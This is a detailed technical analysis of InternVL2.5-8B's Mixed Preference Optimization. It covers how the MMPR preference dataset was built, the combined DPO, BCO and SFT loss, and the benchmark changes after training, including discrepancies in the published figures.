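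Wang and colleagues blame SFT. During SFT, the model predicts each token from the preceding tokens of a reference response, a practice known as teacher forcing. In use, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes, which SFT does not train it to do. Mistakes are more likely in longer responses. If each token had a 1% chance of introducing an error, a five-token answer would be error-free 95% of the time, but a 300-token chain of thought only 5% of the time.

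The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Wang and colleagues gave InternVL2-8B more SFT, using only the preferred responses from their new dataset. Although this training also used teacher forcing, the model's MathVista score with CoT rose to 64.2, above its 62.7 for direct answers. CoT still did worse than direct answers on two other benchmarks, so SFT had not fully solved the problem.

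The quality of the SFT data also seems to matter. Chen, Wang and colleagues removed repetitive and other abnormal examples when they built InternVL2.5, and report substantial improvements in CoT reasoning. Before any preference training, their 78-billion-parameter model scored 3.7 points higher with CoT than without it on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions.

DPO still uses teacher forcing, because it computes each token's probability from the preceding tokens of a stored response. But a similar model wrote the stored responses, so they are closer to what the policy would write itself, and they include bad responses as well as good ones. In *InternVL3*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) still give the mismatch between training and use as the reason for preference training in the next generation of InternVL models.

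Human labels would have been expensive, since a labeller has to compare two long chains of reasoning. Most existing preference datasets with images covered hallucinations (details that are not in the image) in responses about ordinary photographs, and had little on reasoning or scientific diagrams.

### Questions with a known answer

The first of the team's two procedures relies on an answer key. InternVL's *Mixed Preference Optimization*, the documentation for the training code, gives the settings:

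1. The model writes 32 responses to each question, reasoning step by step and ending with "Final answer:" and its answer.
2. A program compares each final answer with the key. Matching responses go into a positive set. All others go into a negative set, including those with no clear final answer.
3. The program pairs positive responses with negative ones, making up to 15 pairs per question.

If 20 of the 32 responses are correct, there are 240 possible pairs. Questions whose responses are all correct or all wrong yield no pairs, so they are excluded. Taking many samples keeps more of the hard questions. A question that the model solves 5% of the time has an 81% chance of yielding at least one pair with 32 samples, but only 19% with four.

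One pair in the dataset concerns a photograph of a restaurant receipt. The question is what the total was, and both responses correctly add three dishes at 12.90, 6.90 and 9.90 ringgit to get 29.70. The preferred response answers 29.70. The dispreferred one then mentions that the customer paid 30.00 in cash and received 0.30 in change, and answers 30.00.

The two responses differ mainly in the final step, so the label identifies a real mistake. But in Razin and colleagues' experiments, pairs of similar responses caused the most likelihood displacement.

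Other pairs train the model in something more basic, such as finishing its answer. In one, the dispreferred response to a question about a chart repeats the same sum until it reaches the length limit. The program counts it as wrong because it never gives a final answer.

### Finishing a response without the image

Many questions about images have no single answer that a program can check. For these, the team devised Dropout Next-Token Prediction (DropoutNTP). The model generates the preferred response with the image as input. The procedure then deletes the second half of that response, and the model completes the text without the image. The first half with its new ending becomes the dispreferred response.

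In one example, the question is which sport a photograph shows. The preferred response identifies it as soccer from the players' uniforms and the ball on the field. This response was cut off just after it mentioned the uniforms, and the model, without the image, continued with the "fact that they're dressed in the appropriate cleats and stadium attire". The new ending was a guess based on what soccer players usually wear, whereas the original ending mentioned the ball, which is in the picture.

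The shared first half has a useful consequence for DPO. Let $a$ be the shared half, $b$ the original ending and $\tilde b$ the ending written without the image $I$. A response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, and the tokens of $a$ contribute the same amount to both responses, so the gap that DPO trains on is

$$h_\theta(x,I,y_w)-h_\theta(x,I,y_l)=h_\theta(b\mid x,I,a)-h_\theta(\tilde b\mid x,I,a)$$

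where $h_\theta(b\mid x,I,a)$ is the log-ratio of the ending alone. The DPO loss therefore depends only on the endings. The policy sees the image during training, so it can learn to favour endings that fit the picture over endings that merely sound likely.

Nobody checks that the preferred response is better. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that responses written with the image may be imperfect, but argue that those completed without it will contain more hallucinations. This is probably true on average, but it need not hold for every pair. In an example about a chart of New York's economic output, the first half of the response includes the important figures, such as the 2019 peak and the 2020 fall. The ending written without the image repeats these figures correctly, and its main fault is an unnecessary remark about the future.

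The team partly intended this. For some questions, they prompt the model to begin with relevant background knowledge or a description of the image, so the first half contains facts to draw on in the second. Wang and colleagues say this prevents a large gap in quality between the two responses, and that such a gap could make training less effective. Cutting the original response early leaves more for the model to invent, while cutting it late may leave two nearly identical responses. The released code cuts halfway by default.

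### Comparing DropoutNTP with other methods

Wang and colleagues compared DropoutNTP with RLAIF-V, a method in which a model splits each response into separate claims and checks them one by one. On questions from one science dataset, DropoutNTP used 571.2 tokens per pair, about 58% of the 992.7 used by RLAIF-V.

They also compared it with three other methods, POVID, STIC and SeVa. They took RLAIF-V's questions and preferred responses, generated new dispreferred responses with each method, and trained InternVL2-8B on the results. The table shows hallucination rates as percentages. Object HalBench measures the share of responses that mention an object that isn't in the image, and the share of object mentions that are false.

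| Source of dispreferred responses | Object HalBench, responses | Object HalBench, mentions | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 18.4 | 8.7 | 40.6 |
| POVID | 10.5 | 5.5 | 38.5 |
| STIC | 9.4 | 5.3 | 37.5 |
| SeVa | 9.1 | 4.6 | 39.6 |
| RLAIF-V | 7.3 | 3.9 | 32.3 |
| DropoutNTP | 7.6 | 4.1 | 31.3 |

DropoutNTP did about as well as RLAIF-V and better than the other three. After reading samples, Wang and colleagues concluded that DropoutNTP's dispreferred responses were better written and that the model therefore learned more from them. They attributed the difference to earlier methods' use of corrupted images. Models are rarely trained on such images and respond to them much worse than to text alone.

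However, every method in this test used RLAIF-V's preferred responses, so the test shows only that finishing a response without the image is a good way to make the worse half of a pair. The complete procedure, which uses its own unchecked preferred responses, might not match RLAIF-V.

### The contents of MMPR

The resulting dataset, MMPR (short for multimodal preference dataset), contains about 2.5 million pairs from the answer-key procedure and 750,000 from DropoutNTP. The questions and images come from 22 existing datasets.

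| Subject | Source datasets | Example | Answer-key pairs | DropoutNTP pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions about images | 4 | VQAv2 | No | Yes |
| Science | 3 | ScienceQA | Yes | Yes |
| Charts and maps | 3 | ChartQA | Yes | Yes |
| Mathematics | 6 | Geometry3K | Yes | Yes |
| Text in images | 5 | TextVQA | Yes | Yes |
| Documents | 1 | DocVQA | No | Yes |

The team left general questions and documents out of the answer-key procedure because simple rules can't reliably check the answers. For example, the key for a VQAv2 question is one word or a short phrase, so a program could mark a correct response wrong for using a synonym or a full sentence.

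With at most 15 pairs per question, 2.5 million pairs could come from as few as 167,000 questions. Many pairs therefore share an image and a question, so the dataset is less varied than its size suggests.

Preferred responses are shorter than dispreferred ones in the answer-key pairs, averaging 300 tokens against 350.5, but longer in the DropoutNTP pairs, averaging 211.4 against 171.2. Both responses in a DropoutNTP pair have the same first half, so the original endings must be roughly 60% longer on average than the new ones. Park and colleagues found that DPO can greatly exaggerate length differences even smaller than these. The two biases may partly cancel here, depending on how the team mixed the pairs.

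### DPO without human feedback

*DreamPRM-1.5* (2025) describes this model's training as aligning its outputs with "human preference data". The team's own documents don't support this. People influenced the preference pairs indirectly, through the questions and answer keys, but no labeller chose between the responses. The DPO loss is the same regardless of who or what ordered the responses.

Some developers who adopted the same training method did add human judgements. *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model trained on about 580,000 preference examples, some of them built from MMPR. People scored the responses in 30,000 of the examples, or about 5%.

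Labels based on correctness avoid the cycles that can occur in human preferences, because every correct response is preferred to every incorrect one. But because the preference never goes the other way, the DPO loss always falls as the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards widens. The labels also don't show which of two correct responses is clearer or more useful.

### Right answers reached by bad reasoning

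The team wanted to improve the model's reasoning, but the answer-key procedure checks only the final answer. A response can reach the right answer through bad reasoning and still count as preferred.

Such responses are a known problem. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) found six recurring types of flawed solution among the correct answers of a 4-billion-parameter mathematics model. One was the "miracle step", where the model reaches a crucial result with no logical connection to what came before.

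Multiple-choice questions make this easier because a model can pick the right letter after an illogical argument, as *Gazal-R1* (2025) notes about medical questions. If InternVL2 guesses on a question with four options, about eight of its 32 responses will be correct. That gives 192 possible pairs, enough to fill the quota of 15, and in each pair the preferred response is correct only by luck.

Wang and colleagues print an example from the dataset that shows how this can happen. A quadrilateral has diagonals that meet at O and have a combined length of 16, and side CD has length 6. The task is to find the perimeter of triangle ABO. The preferred response assumes that the diagonals cut each other in half and that opposite sides are equal. Both are true of a parallelogram, but the shape isn't stated to be one. The response gets 14, which is option D.

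The dispreferred response discusses irrelevant theorems, states that the necessary lengths are missing, and then also gives D as its answer. By the team's stated rule, the two responses should have had the same label. The program may have misread one of the answers, or the team may have applied another filter.

The answer key can be questionable. Another question asks why someone might own a teddy bear with a ribbon, coloured pencils and a patterned blanket. According to the key, the bear was a gift and the owner is a fan of art. The dispreferred response, that the owner is a child who likes teddy bears and drawing, seems at least as reasonable.

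DropoutNTP can penalise bad reasoning that checking the final answer against an answer key would miss. In one pair, the question is which US state is highlighted on a map. The ending written without the image describes the state as "northwest of Hawaii" with more than 1,400 islands, but still concludes that it is Hawaii. DropoutNTP makes this the dispreferred response even though its final answer is correct.

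A more direct remedy is to judge whether each step of the reasoning is correct. *VisualPRM* (2025) introduces a dataset of about 400,000 examples for training a model to do this with images and text. It also reports that existing open models did this poorly, so the InternVL team could not simply have used one of them.

### Pairs from an older model

An older model wrote at least some of the pairs used to train InternVL2.5-8B. According to the download page for the MPO model (OpenGVLab, *InternVL2_5-8B-MPO*) and the release announcement (InternVL, 2024), InternVL2-8B wrote both the preferred and the dispreferred responses for DropoutNTP. For the answer-key pairs, Wang and colleagues name only the "InternVL2 series". The data are therefore off-policy for InternVL2.5-8B, which can make offline training less effective.

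The mismatch is probably smaller than it would be with an unrelated model. InternVL2-8B and InternVL2.5-8B use the same 7-billion-parameter chat model and vision encoders of the same design, so they are likely to write in similar ways. But their mistakes may differ, because the team had removed repetitive examples from InternVL2.5's SFT data. Training against dispreferred responses that repeat endlessly may therefore correct a fault that the newer model rarely has.

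According to InternVL's documentation, InternVL2.5-8B-MPO was trained on only about 400,000 of the roughly three million pairs in MMPR. The corresponding instructions for the earlier InternVL2-8B-MPO give a figure of about one million. The average lengths and the balance between the two procedures describe the whole dataset and may be different in the subset used for training.

Outsiders also cannot reproduce the training exactly, because some of the questions came from InternVL's public demo and the team withheld them to protect users' privacy. The team warns that a model trained on the released data may do worse on three benchmarks of general questions and hallucination, and recommends making additional pairs with DropoutNTP to compensate.

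## How Mixed Preference Optimisation combines DPO with two other losses

The MPO in InternVL2.5-8B-MPO stands for Mixed Preference Optimisation, a training loss that combines DPO with two others. These are Binary Classifier Optimisation (BCO), which classifies each response individually as good or bad, and an SFT loss on the preferred response. In the InternVL team's experiments, the SFT term accounted for nearly all of MPO's advantage over plain DPO, which often left the model unable to give a readable answer.

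### The formula

MPO is a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = 0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCO}} + 1.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

The DPO part is the usual loss. With $\hat r_\theta$ again standing for the implicit reward, the other two parts for a single pair are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\delta\big)-\log\sigma\big(\delta-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

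where $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the preferred response and $\delta$ is a threshold called the reward shift.

Mixed Preference Optimisation combines three losses. DPO trains the model to recognise which of two responses is better, BCO trains it to recognise how good each response is in absolute terms, and SFT trains it to write the preferred one. OpenGVLab compared several preference losses before choosing DPO and BCO.

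MPO needs hardly more compute or memory than DPO. All three losses use log-probabilities that a DPO trainer already computes, and MPO stores only one extra number, $\delta$. Hugging Face now supports the combination in its DPO trainer, where a developer lists the three losses and their weights. The formula isn't specific to images, so the same settings work for a text-only model.

### What BCO adds

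*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduces BCO for feedback that DPO can't use, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response. BCO treats the implicit reward as the output of a classifier, and training pushes it above the threshold $\delta$ for good responses and below $\delta$ for bad ones.

This turns out to be closely related to DPO. For one pair, let $p = e^{-(\hat r_w-\delta)}$ and $q = e^{\hat r_l-\delta}$, where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the two implicit rewards. Since $-\log\sigma(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$, the BCO loss is

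$$\log\big[(1+p)(1+q)\big]=\log(1+pq+p+q)$$

The threshold cancels in the product $pq$, which equals $e^{-(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)}$, so the DPO loss is $\log(1+pq)$. Because $p$ and $q$ are both positive, the BCO loss is always larger than the DPO loss. Reducing the BCO loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss, which is why Jung and colleagues expect training on separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels to also teach preferences.

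The upper bound is closest to the DPO loss when $p+q$ is smallest, which happens when $\delta$ is halfway between the two rewards. Responses that are labelled separately don't come in pairs, so Jung and colleagues set $\delta$ to the midpoint between the average reward of good responses and the average reward of bad ones. They track this midpoint as a moving average over recent batches.

They tested the shift by training a 1.6-billion-parameter StableLM model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on Anthropic's dialogues and on UltraFeedback, with GPT-4 as the judge. The classifier loss did worse than DPO without the shift. Adding the shift improved the results for both models on both datasets, and the method then beat DPO in two of the four combinations of model and dataset.

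The original BCO also corrects for differences between the prompts of good and bad examples. If a chatbot is good at writing but bad at programming, most of its thumbs-up labels will come from writing requests and most of its thumbs-down labels from programming requests. BCO reweights the bad examples so that the two sets of prompts match. MPO doesn't need this step because every prompt in its dataset has one preferred and one dispreferred response.

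### An absolute standard that moves

The word "absolute" is a little misleading for BCO, because the threshold $\delta$ moves with the rewards. If the implicit rewards of all responses fall by one point, $\delta$ eventually falls by one point too, and the BCO loss returns to its previous value.

Suppose a preferred response has an implicit reward of −0.4 and the dispreferred one has −1.1. With a threshold of zero, the preferred response is below the threshold when it should be above it, and adds 0.913 to the loss. With a threshold of −0.75, the midpoint of the two rewards, the same response is above the threshold and adds only 0.533. When the threshold is exactly at the midpoint, the BCO loss for a pair depends only on the margin between the two rewards, as the DPO loss does.

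BCO therefore gives little lasting protection against likelihood displacement. It can resist a sudden fall in likelihood because its threshold is a moving average and lags behind, but a slow general decline would lower the threshold too.

BCO adds a comparison across prompts. DPO compares a response only with the other response in its pair, so it doesn't penalise the model when the correct answer to one question has a lower implicit reward than a wrong answer to another. BCO compares both answers with the same threshold, pushing the correct one's reward above it and the wrong one's below.

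That makes good sense for pairs based on an answer key, where the labels mean "correct" and "incorrect" on every question. It makes less sense for pairs in which the model finished the rejected response without seeing the image. In those pairs, the label means only that one response is probably better than the other, but BCO treats the preferred response as good even if it contains mistakes.

### The two earlier policies under MPO

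The table shows MPO applied to the two policies used earlier to explain likelihood displacement, assuming $\beta = 0.1$, $\delta = 0$ and a preferred response of 20 tokens.

| | Reference model | Policy that raises the preferred response | Policy that lowers both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, preferred | −40 | −38 | −44 |
| Implicit rewards | 0 and 0 | 0.2 and −0.3 | −0.4 and −1.1 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.474 | 0.403 |
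| BCO loss | 1.386 | 1.152 | 1.200 |
| SFT loss | 2.000 | 1.900 | 2.200 |
| MPO loss | 2.832 | 2.510 | 2.763 |

DPO alone favours the policy that lowers both, but MPO favours the other policy because of the SFT term. After weighting, the DPO loss is 0.057 lower for the policy that lowers both. The BCO loss is 0.010 lower for the other policy, which isn't enough to change the order, but the SFT loss is 0.300 lower for that policy. If the threshold moved to each policy's midpoint, BCO would also favour the policy that lowers both, but MPO would still favour the other policy, whose total loss would be 2.510 against 2.736.

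The SFT term also fixes the problem in Xu and colleagues' counterexample, in which a policy with a DPO loss of zero gave 90% of its probability to a response that no labeller had seen and only 10% to the preferred response. If the preferred response is a single token, its SFT loss is 2.30 under this policy, compared with zero under a policy that always gives the preferred response. MPO therefore distinguishes between the two policies, because moving probability from the preferred response to an unseen one increases the SFT loss.

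A theoretical drawback of combining the losses is that MPO's best policy differs from RLHF's, even when DPO's assumptions hold. This is because the SFT term rewards the policy for imitating the preferred responses in the dataset, whatever their implicit rewards.

### Why length matters

The result depends on the assumed response length of 20 tokens. The SFT loss is an average per token, so the same change in a response's total log-probability changes it less when the response is longer. Preferred responses in the answer-key part of the InternVL team's dataset average 300 tokens. At that length, with the same log-probabilities as in the table, the MPO loss is 0.736 for the policy that raises the preferred response and 0.709 for the one that lowers both. The policy that lowers both has the lower loss when responses are longer than about 127 tokens.

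The gradient of each loss determines how strongly it raises the preferred response's log-probability. At the start of training, with $\beta$ at 0.1 and $\delta$ at zero, this strength is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.04 for DPO, 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01 for BCO, and one divided by the number of tokens for the SFT term.

| Tokens in preferred response | Push from DPO | Push from BCO | Push from SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
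| 20 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| 300 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.003 |

So although SFT has the largest weight in the formula, it is the weakest of the three at first for a typical chain of thought. (DPO and BCO also push the dispreferred response down, with the same combined strength of 0.05, and this is what can drag the preferred response down with it.)

DPO's push shrinks as the margin grows during training, while the SFT term's push stays at one over the response length. For a 300-token response, DPO's push falls below the SFT term's once the margin passes about 3.1. DPO therefore accounts for most of the early separation between good and bad responses, and the SFT term matters more later, when widening the margin further would bring little benefit.

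Longer responses tend to have larger changes in total log-probability, so holding the totals fixed understates the effect of the SFT term. If the average change per token in a 300-token response were the same as in the 20-token example, the DPO loss would be close to zero for both policies, and the SFT term would still favour, by 0.3, the policy that makes the preferred response more likely.

### Training settings

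The weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 1 come from the team's experiments on the older model, InternVL2-8B. Those experiments used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, five times the current default in Hugging Face's DPO trainer. The two released 8-billion-parameter models had separate training scripts, and their published instructions also differ.

| | InternVL2-8B-MPO | InternVL2.5-8B-MPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | MMPR | MMPR, version 1.1 |
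| Pairs used | About 1 million | About 400,000 |
| Version of Hugging Face's training library | 0.9.6 | 0.10.1 |

InternVL's guide to the newer model doesn't list the learning rate, $\beta$ or loss weights, which are set in its script. OpenGVLab's download page gives the MPO formula with symbols in place of the weights. The loss is therefore well documented for both models, but the exact values for the older model may not be the ones used to train InternVL2.5-8B-MPO.

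Other developers add an SFT term to DPO for similar reasons. SWIFT, another training toolkit, does so to stabilise training, with a default weight of 1, according to its *Human Preference Alignment Training Documentation*. Its example command for LLaVA, a model that also takes images and text, sets the weight to 0.1. The right weight probably depends on the length and quality of the responses.

### Comparing the losses

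The team tested the parts of MPO on InternVL2-8B. One benchmark was M3CoT, a set of multi-step reasoning questions about images. The table gives the score with CoT and the share of unparseable responses, from which the evaluation could not extract an answer.

| Training | M3CoT score with CoT | Unparseable responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.7 | 16.4% |
| DPO with an SFT term | 78.9 | 0.4% |
| MPO | 79.1 | 0.3% |

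MPO scores 6.4 points higher than DPO on M3CoT. Adding the SFT term accounts for 6.2 of those points and removes nearly all the unparseable responses. Adding BCO accounts for the other 0.2 points, or two questions in a thousand, which could easily be chance. On some other benchmarks, DPO with an SFT term scored higher than the full MPO loss.

BCO's small effect is unsurprising because it overlaps so much with DPO. Both losses fall when the margin between the implicit rewards widens, and they measure nearly the same thing when BCO's threshold is near the midpoint of those rewards. Jung and colleagues found that BCO could replace DPO on paired data with similar results, so adding it to DPO may bring little further improvement. A developer who wants a simpler recipe could probably leave BCO out.

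It is harder to tell how much the SFT term improves reasoning and how much it just gets the model to finish its answer. If 16.4% of the DPO model's M3CoT answers were unparseable and counted as wrong, getting 38% of those questions right would raise its score from 72.7 to 78.9. Guessing alone would get about 25% right on questions with four options. The DPO model may therefore have reasoned nearly as well as the others on the questions where it gave a clear answer.

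This hardly matters to users, because an unreadable answer is useless however good the reasoning behind it, but it does change what we can conclude about DPO from the experiment. The preference signal seems to have worked, but training damaged the model's ability to produce ordinary text, as one would expect from likelihood displacement. The learning rate may also have contributed. Mahadik and colleagues found that the wrong combination of learning rate and $\beta$ could make DPO leave a model worse than before, so a setting that suits MPO may be too aggressive for DPO without the SFT term.

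These results look very different from those on UltraFeedback, where adding an SFT term lowered DPO's AlpacaEval 2 score on all four models that Im, Pang and their colleagues tested. There are at least two likely reasons. One is that the preferred responses in UltraFeedback came from many other models, and imitating them could make a model's own writing worse, whereas InternVL2-8B was imitating responses from its own family of models. Another is that AlpacaEval 2 compares the overall quality of two answers, while M3CoT checks whether the final answer is right, so a model that reliably finishes in the expected format has a large advantage.

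### Moving the reference model

One variant the team tried, TR-DPO, updates the reference model during training instead of keeping it frozen. Hugging Face's version updates the reference every 512 steps by default, replacing it with a mixture of 60% of the current policy's parameters and 40% of the old reference's.

With a moving reference model, InternVL2-8B scored 66.8 on M3CoT, lower than with plain DPO and even lower than the 68.5 it reached after SFT on the preferred responses alone.

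Xu and colleagues improved PPO by letting its reference model slowly follow the policy, but the reference has a different role in DPO. In PPO it affects only the KL penalty, and a separate reward model scores the responses. In DPO the reference is part of the implicit reward. When it moves towards the policy, the log-ratios shrink and so do the margins, so pairs that the policy had already learned regain their influence.

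A pair with a margin of 2 has a weight of 0.12 in the DPO gradient. If the reference model became identical to the policy, the margin would fall to zero and the weight would return to 0.5. Training would then push the two responses apart as strongly as at the beginning, and this could happen again after every update of the reference model. A frozen reference normally prevents this by keeping the weight of a well-learned pair small. This repeated pushing could plausibly explain the poor score, though a badly chosen update schedule could also be responsible.

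### Blaming SFT and then adding it back

MPO was meant to fix the weak CoT reasoning of the team's earlier models, which the team had blamed on SFT's teacher forcing. It seems contradictory, then, that MPO includes an SFT loss and gives it the largest of the three weights.

OpenGVLab says it included the term to help the model learn to generate the preferred responses. That describes what SFT does, but it doesn't answer the objection, since the original SFT training was also meant to teach the model to generate good responses.

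A better defence is that the two stages train the model to imitate different text. The original SFT data came from many sources, while an InternVL2 model wrote the preferred responses in MMPR, so the mismatch between training and use should be smaller with MMPR. The MathVista results fit this defence, because further SFT on only the preferred responses improved InternVL2-8B's score with CoT. The harm to reasoning therefore does not seem to come from SFT itself.

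SFT alone on these responses scored 68.5 on M3CoT, and adding DPO raised this to 78.9. This gain of 10.4 points is larger than the 6.2 points that DPO gained from the SFT term. The SFT term accounts for most of the improvement over plain DPO, but adding the dispreferred responses to SFT makes a bigger difference, and the best results need both.

The experiment cannot show that DPO helps by reducing the mismatch the team had blamed. DPO also uses teacher forcing, so the model never continues its own text during training. A simpler explanation could be that DPO trains the model on wrong answers as well as right ones. SFT makes a mistaken step less likely only indirectly, by making other steps more likely. To separate the two explanations, one could train the same model on preference pairs from a very different model. Most of DPO's benefit should disappear if the mismatch is the main problem,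 but much of it should remain if the benefit comes from learning from mistakes.

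## What preference training changed in InternVL2.5-8B

MPO raised InternVL2.5-8B's average score on eight public benchmarks by 2.3 points. The model improved most at reading text in images and solving mathematical problems, and did slightly worse on college-level questions. It is less clear how much of the gain came from comparing good responses with bad ones, because the team tested the alternative, imitating only the good responses, on an older model but not on InternVL2.5-8B.

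### Scores before and after

OpenGVLab published these scores on the model's download page. The averages in the last row come from the eight individual scores.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench v1.1 | A wide range of visual skills, with multiple-choice questions | 82.5 | 82.4 | −0.1 |
| MMStar | Questions that require looking at the image | 63.2 | 65.7 | +2.5 |
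| MMMU | College-level questions in many subjects | 56.2 | 54.9 | −1.3 |
| MathVista | Mathematical problems with images | 64.5 | 68.9 | +4.4 |
| HallusionBench | Resistance to hallucinations and visual illusions | 49.0 | 51.4 | +2.4 |
| AI2D | Science diagrams | 84.6 | 84.5 | −0.1 |
| OCRBench | Reading text in images | 82.1 | 88.3 | +6.2 |
| MMVet | Open-ended questions that combine several skills | 62.8 | 66.9 | +4.1 |
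| Average | | 68.1 | 70.4 | +2.3 |

The eight scores average 68.1 before MPO, and the gain is 2.3 points. OpenGVLab's table mistakenly gives the earlier average as 68.9, which would make the gain only 1.5 points. The summary on InternVL's release page has the correct gain, but the full table on the same page repeats the error.

OCRBench accounts for about a third of the total gain. On the other seven benchmarks, the average gain is 1.7 points.

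Preference training closed about two thirds of the gap in average score between InternVL2.5-8B and InternVL2.5-26B, a model three times its size that averaged 71.6 before MPO. After MPO, the smaller model scored higher than the larger one without MPO on MathVista (68.9 against 68.0) and OCRBench (88.3 against 85.4). However, it may lose some of its speed advantage if it writes out its reasoning where the larger model gives a short answer.

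### Results at other sizes

OpenGVLab trained seven sizes of InternVL2.5 with MPO. The table shows how much each model's scores changed.

| Model | Average of eight | MathVista | OCRBench | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | +1.5 | +5.9 | +6.2 | −0.4 |
| 2B | +2.1 | +5.3 | +4.0 | +1.8 |
| 4B | +2.5 | +4.5 | +6.0 | −0.2 |
| 8B | +2.3 | +4.4 | +6.2 | −1.3 |
| 26B | +1.1 | +4.8 | +5.8 | −3.0 |
| 38B | +2.0 | +1.4 | +4.4 | −0.5 |
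| 78B | +1.5 | +3.2 | +5.9 | −1.7 |

MathVista and OCRBench scores rose at every model size, so those gains are very unlikely to be due to chance. MMMU scores fell at six of the seven sizes. Most of the falls are small, but together they suggest that MPO did not help with MMMU questions and may have slightly lowered scores.

Single scores are less reliable than these patterns. For the 78-billion-parameter model after MPO, the download page lists 73.8 on MathVista and 71.4 on MMVet, while the release page lists 76.5 and 73.6. The model scored 71.8 on MMVet before MPO, so its score either fell by 0.4 points or rose by 1.8, depending on the page.

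The starting scores also differ between sources. Zhu and colleagues list InternVL2.5-4B at 64.1 on MathVista, while OpenGVLab lists it at 60.8. Using the higher figure reduces that model's gain from 4.5 points to 1.2. Zhu and colleagues also list InternVL2.5-8B at 50.1 on HallusionBench, which would reduce its gain there from 2.4 points to 1.3.

### Whether both models had the same prompt

A model's score can depend on whether the prompt asks for a chain of thought (CoT). InternVL's documentation specifies a CoT prompt for testing the MPO models but does not specify the prompt for the starting models. If InternVL2.5-8B was tested without a CoT prompt before MPO and with one afterwards, some of the gain could come from the prompt.

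Results for the older InternVL2-8B show how much this can matter. Wang and colleagues tested it on MathVista with both kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | Before MPO | After MPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 58.3 | 64.5 | +6.2 |
| CoT | 56.8 | 67.0 | +10.2 |

The headline gain of 8.7 points comes from comparing direct answers before MPO with CoT answers after it. Using the best prompt for each model is a reasonable way to measure what a user would gain, but it combines the effect of MPO with the effect of switching to CoT. With direct answers both before and after, MPO added 6.2 points, so the improvement does not depend entirely on CoT.

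The starting InternVL2.5 models probably did use CoT on MMMU. The 78-billion-parameter model's starting score was 70.0, and Chen, Wang and colleagues had passed 70 with that model only by using CoT. Using CoT from the start could help explain why MMMU scores fell. InternVL2-8B's MMMU score rose from 51.2 to 54.0 after MPO, but its starting score was probably for direct answers, because its other starting scores in the same comparison were.

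The prompt could also affect OCRBench, which accepts an answer if the correct text appears anywhere in it. A model that first writes out all the text it can read has an advantage over one that gives a single word. It is also plausible that the model became better at reading, because five of the datasets used to build the preference pairs consist of questions about text in images. Running the starting model with the CoT prompt would show how much of the gain comes from the prompt and how much from better reading.

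### What imitation alone achieved

MPO includes an SFT loss on the preferred responses, so some of its benefit may come from imitating good answers. To measure this, Wang and colleagues trained one copy of InternVL2-8B with SFT on the preferred responses and another with MPO on the full pairs. The table gives both models' scores with CoT. The questions in POPE are about whether a particular object is in a picture.

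| Benchmark | Before | SFT on preferred responses | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3CoT | 57.0 | 67.8 | 79.2 |
| MathVista | 56.8 | 64.2 | 67.0 |
| MMVet | 54.7 | 53.8 | 56.2 |
| POPE | 82.9 | 84.0 | 88.1 |

SFT alone raised the MathVista score by 7.4 points, nearly three quarters of MPO's 10.2-point gain. Its gain was about half of MPO's on M3CoT and about a fifth on POPE, and it slightly lowered the MMVet score. MPO scored higher than SFT on all four benchmarks, so the dispreferred responses were useful, but on MathVista they added much less than the 10.2-point gain suggests.

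MPO's advantage over SFT is largest on M3CoT, at 11.4 points, but this benchmark is not an independent test of general reasoning. The team used M3CoT questions to build the preference data, so both models were trained on questions of the same kind. That makes the comparison fair, but the gap may be smaller on unfamiliar questions. On MathVista it was 2.8 points.

Many of MathVista's questions come from existing datasets, and some of these, such as Geometry3K and ChartQA, are also sources for the preference pairs. Even if no test question appears in the training data, the model may have seen many similar ones. Overlap does not guarantee a gain, though, since AI2D is also a source dataset and InternVL2.5-8B's score on it did not improve.

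The results of the SFT test may not carry over to InternVL2.5-8B. It scored 64.5 on MathVista before preference training, about the same as InternVL2-8B after SFT on the preferred responses. An older model wrote at least some of those responses, so InternVL2.5-8B may have had less to learn from imitating them. In that case, the dispreferred responses would explain a larger share of its gain. Checking this would require a similar test on InternVL2.5-8B.

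### Effects on text-only tasks

Wang and colleagues also checked whether training on images had damaged InternVL2-8B's ability to work with text alone. Its average on 13 text-only benchmarks rose from 62.1 to 63.0 after MPO, while the SFT model scored 62.0.

Three benchmarks account for all of this gain. The score on TheoremQA, a set of difficult science problems, rose from 15.6 to 20.8. Scores also rose from 52.3 to 56.4 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions, and from 58.8 to 61.5 on MBPP, a programming test. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 73.2 to 71.0.

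Wang and colleagues convincingly attribute the IFEval result to the answer-key pairs, which also penalised responses that ignored the required format. The fall on MMLU resembles the later falls on MMMU, which also requires a lot of factual knowledge. MPO may improve a model's reasoning without adding to its factual knowledge.

### Hallucination

InternVL2.5-8B's gain of 2.4 points on HallusionBench is encouraging but uncertain, given the different starting scores. The 26-billion-parameter model's score fell by 0.5 points.

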